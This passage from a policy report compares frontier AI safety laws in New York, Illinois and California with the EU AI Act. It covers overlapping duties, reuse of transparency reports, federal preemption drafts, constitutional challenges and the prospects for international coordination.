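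New York also doesn't accept compliance with another law as a substitute for compliance with its own. The RAISE Act's duties are "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law". The engrossed Illinois bill, an official text from before final passage, has almost the same sentence. A developer that fails to report one incident could therefore face penalties in several places, and an EU fine probably wouldn't be a defence in New York.

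The most useful shortcut applies to transparency reports. In all three states, a developer can publish the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, even if it wrote that document for another purpose. A company could therefore take its Model Report for the AI Office, remove the confidential details, add any missing items, such as a way for the public to contact it, and publish the result for all three states. Illinois also requires machine-readable summaries. The state laws have no similar clause for frontier AI frameworks, so a company's EU framework can meet that requirement only if the published version covers all ten state topics.

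### What the EU accepts as proof

The Code can help a signatory show that it complies with Article 55, but only a harmonised standard would create a presumption of conformity, and only for the duties it covered. A provider that followed a standard for cybersecurity alone, for example, would still have to show that its evaluations and incident reporting were adequate. No harmonised standard for the systemic-risk duties appears to exist yet. European standards bodies' work on the AI Act has so far focused on high-risk systems.

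A company may give the AI Office text it first wrote for California. A non-signatory such as Meta has the most reason to try this, because it has to write its own case for compliance. Its state framework could help show how it tests for biological and cyber risks and protects its weights. But the company would have to add the subjects state law leaves out, such as manipulation, or explain why its approach is adequate without them.

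#### Is there a standard that every regime could cite?

The best-known international candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which describes how an organisation should manage its work with AI. It could support the parts of a framework that deal with responsibility and internal review, but it doesn't set thresholds for dangerous capabilities or explain how to test whether a model helps people make weapons. The SL5 Task Force is still working towards a standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels for model weights.

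State law would give such a standard some influence. Large developers already have to describe how they use national and international standards. California's Department of Technology must consider thresholds in international standards when it recommends changes to the definition of a frontier model. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. But following a standard creates no presumption of compliance in any of the three states, so a common standard would reduce developers' work in writing frameworks more than it would reduce their legal risk.

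### Will federal law replace the state laws?

A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it.

President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. CSIS reports that his December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) adds that the order directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models, intended to preempt state laws.

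An executive order can't repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Crowell & Moring doubts that an FCC standard would survive a legal challenge without clear authority from Congress. Neither the task force nor any developer appears to have sued over the three frontier laws. The largest developers may not want to. OpenAI, for example, endorsed the Illinois bill.

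In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light national law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws. Lawmakers from both parties have since worked on stricter versions.

#### The drafts of 2026

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The bill would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". This would probably suspend most of the three state laws, because their duties begin when a company trains a frontier model.

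The draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, twice as often as Illinois does, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years, Sparks Revolt* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law.

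*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that goes further. The draft would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, a power that no state has under the three frontier laws. The article also cites a September Reuters report that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

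Neither draft has become law, and bills lapse if they haven't passed by the time a new Congress convenes in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours of its release, even though one of its two sponsors was a Democrat, so a new bill will probably need stronger safety duties or weaker preemption. President Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

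The most plausible compromise is the Senate draft's: strict federal duties in exchange for limits on the states. Negotiating it will take time, so a developer should expect the New York and Illinois laws to take effect on 1 January and shouldn't postpone its preparations in the hope that Congress will intervene.

### Is one national law better than three state laws?

The main argument for preemption is cost. States had proposed more than 1,000 AI laws in 2025 when Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) made this argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. They argue that Congress should govern the national market for AI models, while states should punish harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud. They worry most about start-ups, which often have no lawyer on staff. They cite a study that found small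 companies' profits fell by 12% after Europe's privacy law took effect, compared with less than 5% for large companies.

This argument is much stronger against state AI laws in general than against these three. Few start-ups will train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and any that do will have only basic duties until their revenue exceeds $500 million. Perault and Ramaswamy also wrote before New York adopted the revenue threshold.

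The three laws are also fairly consistent with one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as closely aligned, and Crowell & Moring conclude that they have in effect created a national standard. OpenAI has said much the same.

The state laws could still diverge. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and Michigan's would require third-party evaluation. States may interpret even identical wording differently, since each has its own agency, attorney general and courts. Illinois seems to want to avoid such differences within its own borders. Its engrossed bill reserved the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago could not add its own rules.

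The main argument against preemption is that a federal law might be weaker, or might never come. Before signing the Illinois Act, Governor Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests", according to the Daily Herald. Governor Newsom justified SB 53 partly by the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

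A federal law may not be weaker than the three state laws in every respect. More frequent audits or a power to block models would go beyond what those laws require. Much depends on what Congress offers in exchange for preemption. A law with binding duties, enough staff to enforce them and a single incident report could improve safety and lower compliance costs. If Congress only suspended the state rules, the United States would be left with voluntary promises from developers.

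CSIS suggests letting states continue to experiment and putting what works into a federal law. Congress could also set a national minimum and let states add to it. That would protect the Illinois audit, but companies would still have to follow several sets of rules, so supporters of preemption would gain little.

### Could a court strike the state laws down?

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not unduly burden such trade even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Perault and Ramaswamy think that many state AI bills risk violating it. They rely on the rules that a state law's burden on interstate commerce must not be "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, and that a state may not control conduct entirely outside its borders.

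The Supreme Court first set out the balancing test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the farmers affected were in other states. The Court reasoned that farmers could change all their operations, keep separate herds for California or stop selling there, and that higher costs were not enough to make the law unconstitutional.

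An AI developer has fewer options than a farmer because it can't easily train a separate model for California and can't control where people use a model whose weights it has published. But the state laws mostly require documents and reports, and they don't regulate how a developer trains its model. This paperwork costs a company with $500 million in revenue far less than rebuilding barns costs a farmer, so a challenge based on cost alone would probably fail under *Ross*.

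The objection that a state law regulates conduct outside the state is somewhat stronger against California's SB 53 than against New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 isn't limited to models with a connection to California, so a court might refuse to apply it to a company that neither trains nor offers its model there. The RAISE Act has such a limit, but Perault and Ramaswamy object that it could still cover an out-of-state developer if someone else deploys its model in New York. They also cite a 2025 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices because it controlled sales between companies in other states. That law regulated the sales themselves, while the RAISE Act applies only if a model has some connection to New York.

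Free speech may be a more serious problem. Perault and Ramaswamy note that the federal appeals court that covers California has found that comparable disclosure rules for social media companies violated the First Amendment. A developer could argue that a state can't force it to publish its opinions about catastrophic risk. The state could answer that it mainly asks for facts about a product, such as which tests the company ran, and courts are usually more lenient towards such requirements. If the developer won, the court might strike down the requirement to publish frameworks but leave the requirements for private filings and incident reports in place.

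### Is a common international rule likely?

The EU wants a global agreement on AI and sees the American election as an opportunity. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report from November that the EU hopes a weakened President Trump and public anger at technology companies will make a deal easier. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss the subject with Congress but expected it to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the EU was pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argued that incidents such as the one involving Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

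Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and several civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support it. As Uuk describes them, neither the EU's plan nor Canada's would let a developer satisfy one law by complying with another.

Anthropic's Frontier Model Transparency Framework is a proposed rule for legislators to use at state, federal or international level. It covers only the largest developers. CSIS was surprised that the framework contains no security measures, because nearly every other text CSIS compared includes protections for model weights. If governments adopted it unchanged as a common rule, they would lose one of the duties on which existing laws most agree.

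Without waiting for a treaty, the California and New York legislatures could take the narrower step of letting state agencies accept an incident report written for the AI Office in place of the state's own form. A developer would have to add only the few details that the Code doesn't ask for, and the state deadlines could stay as they are.
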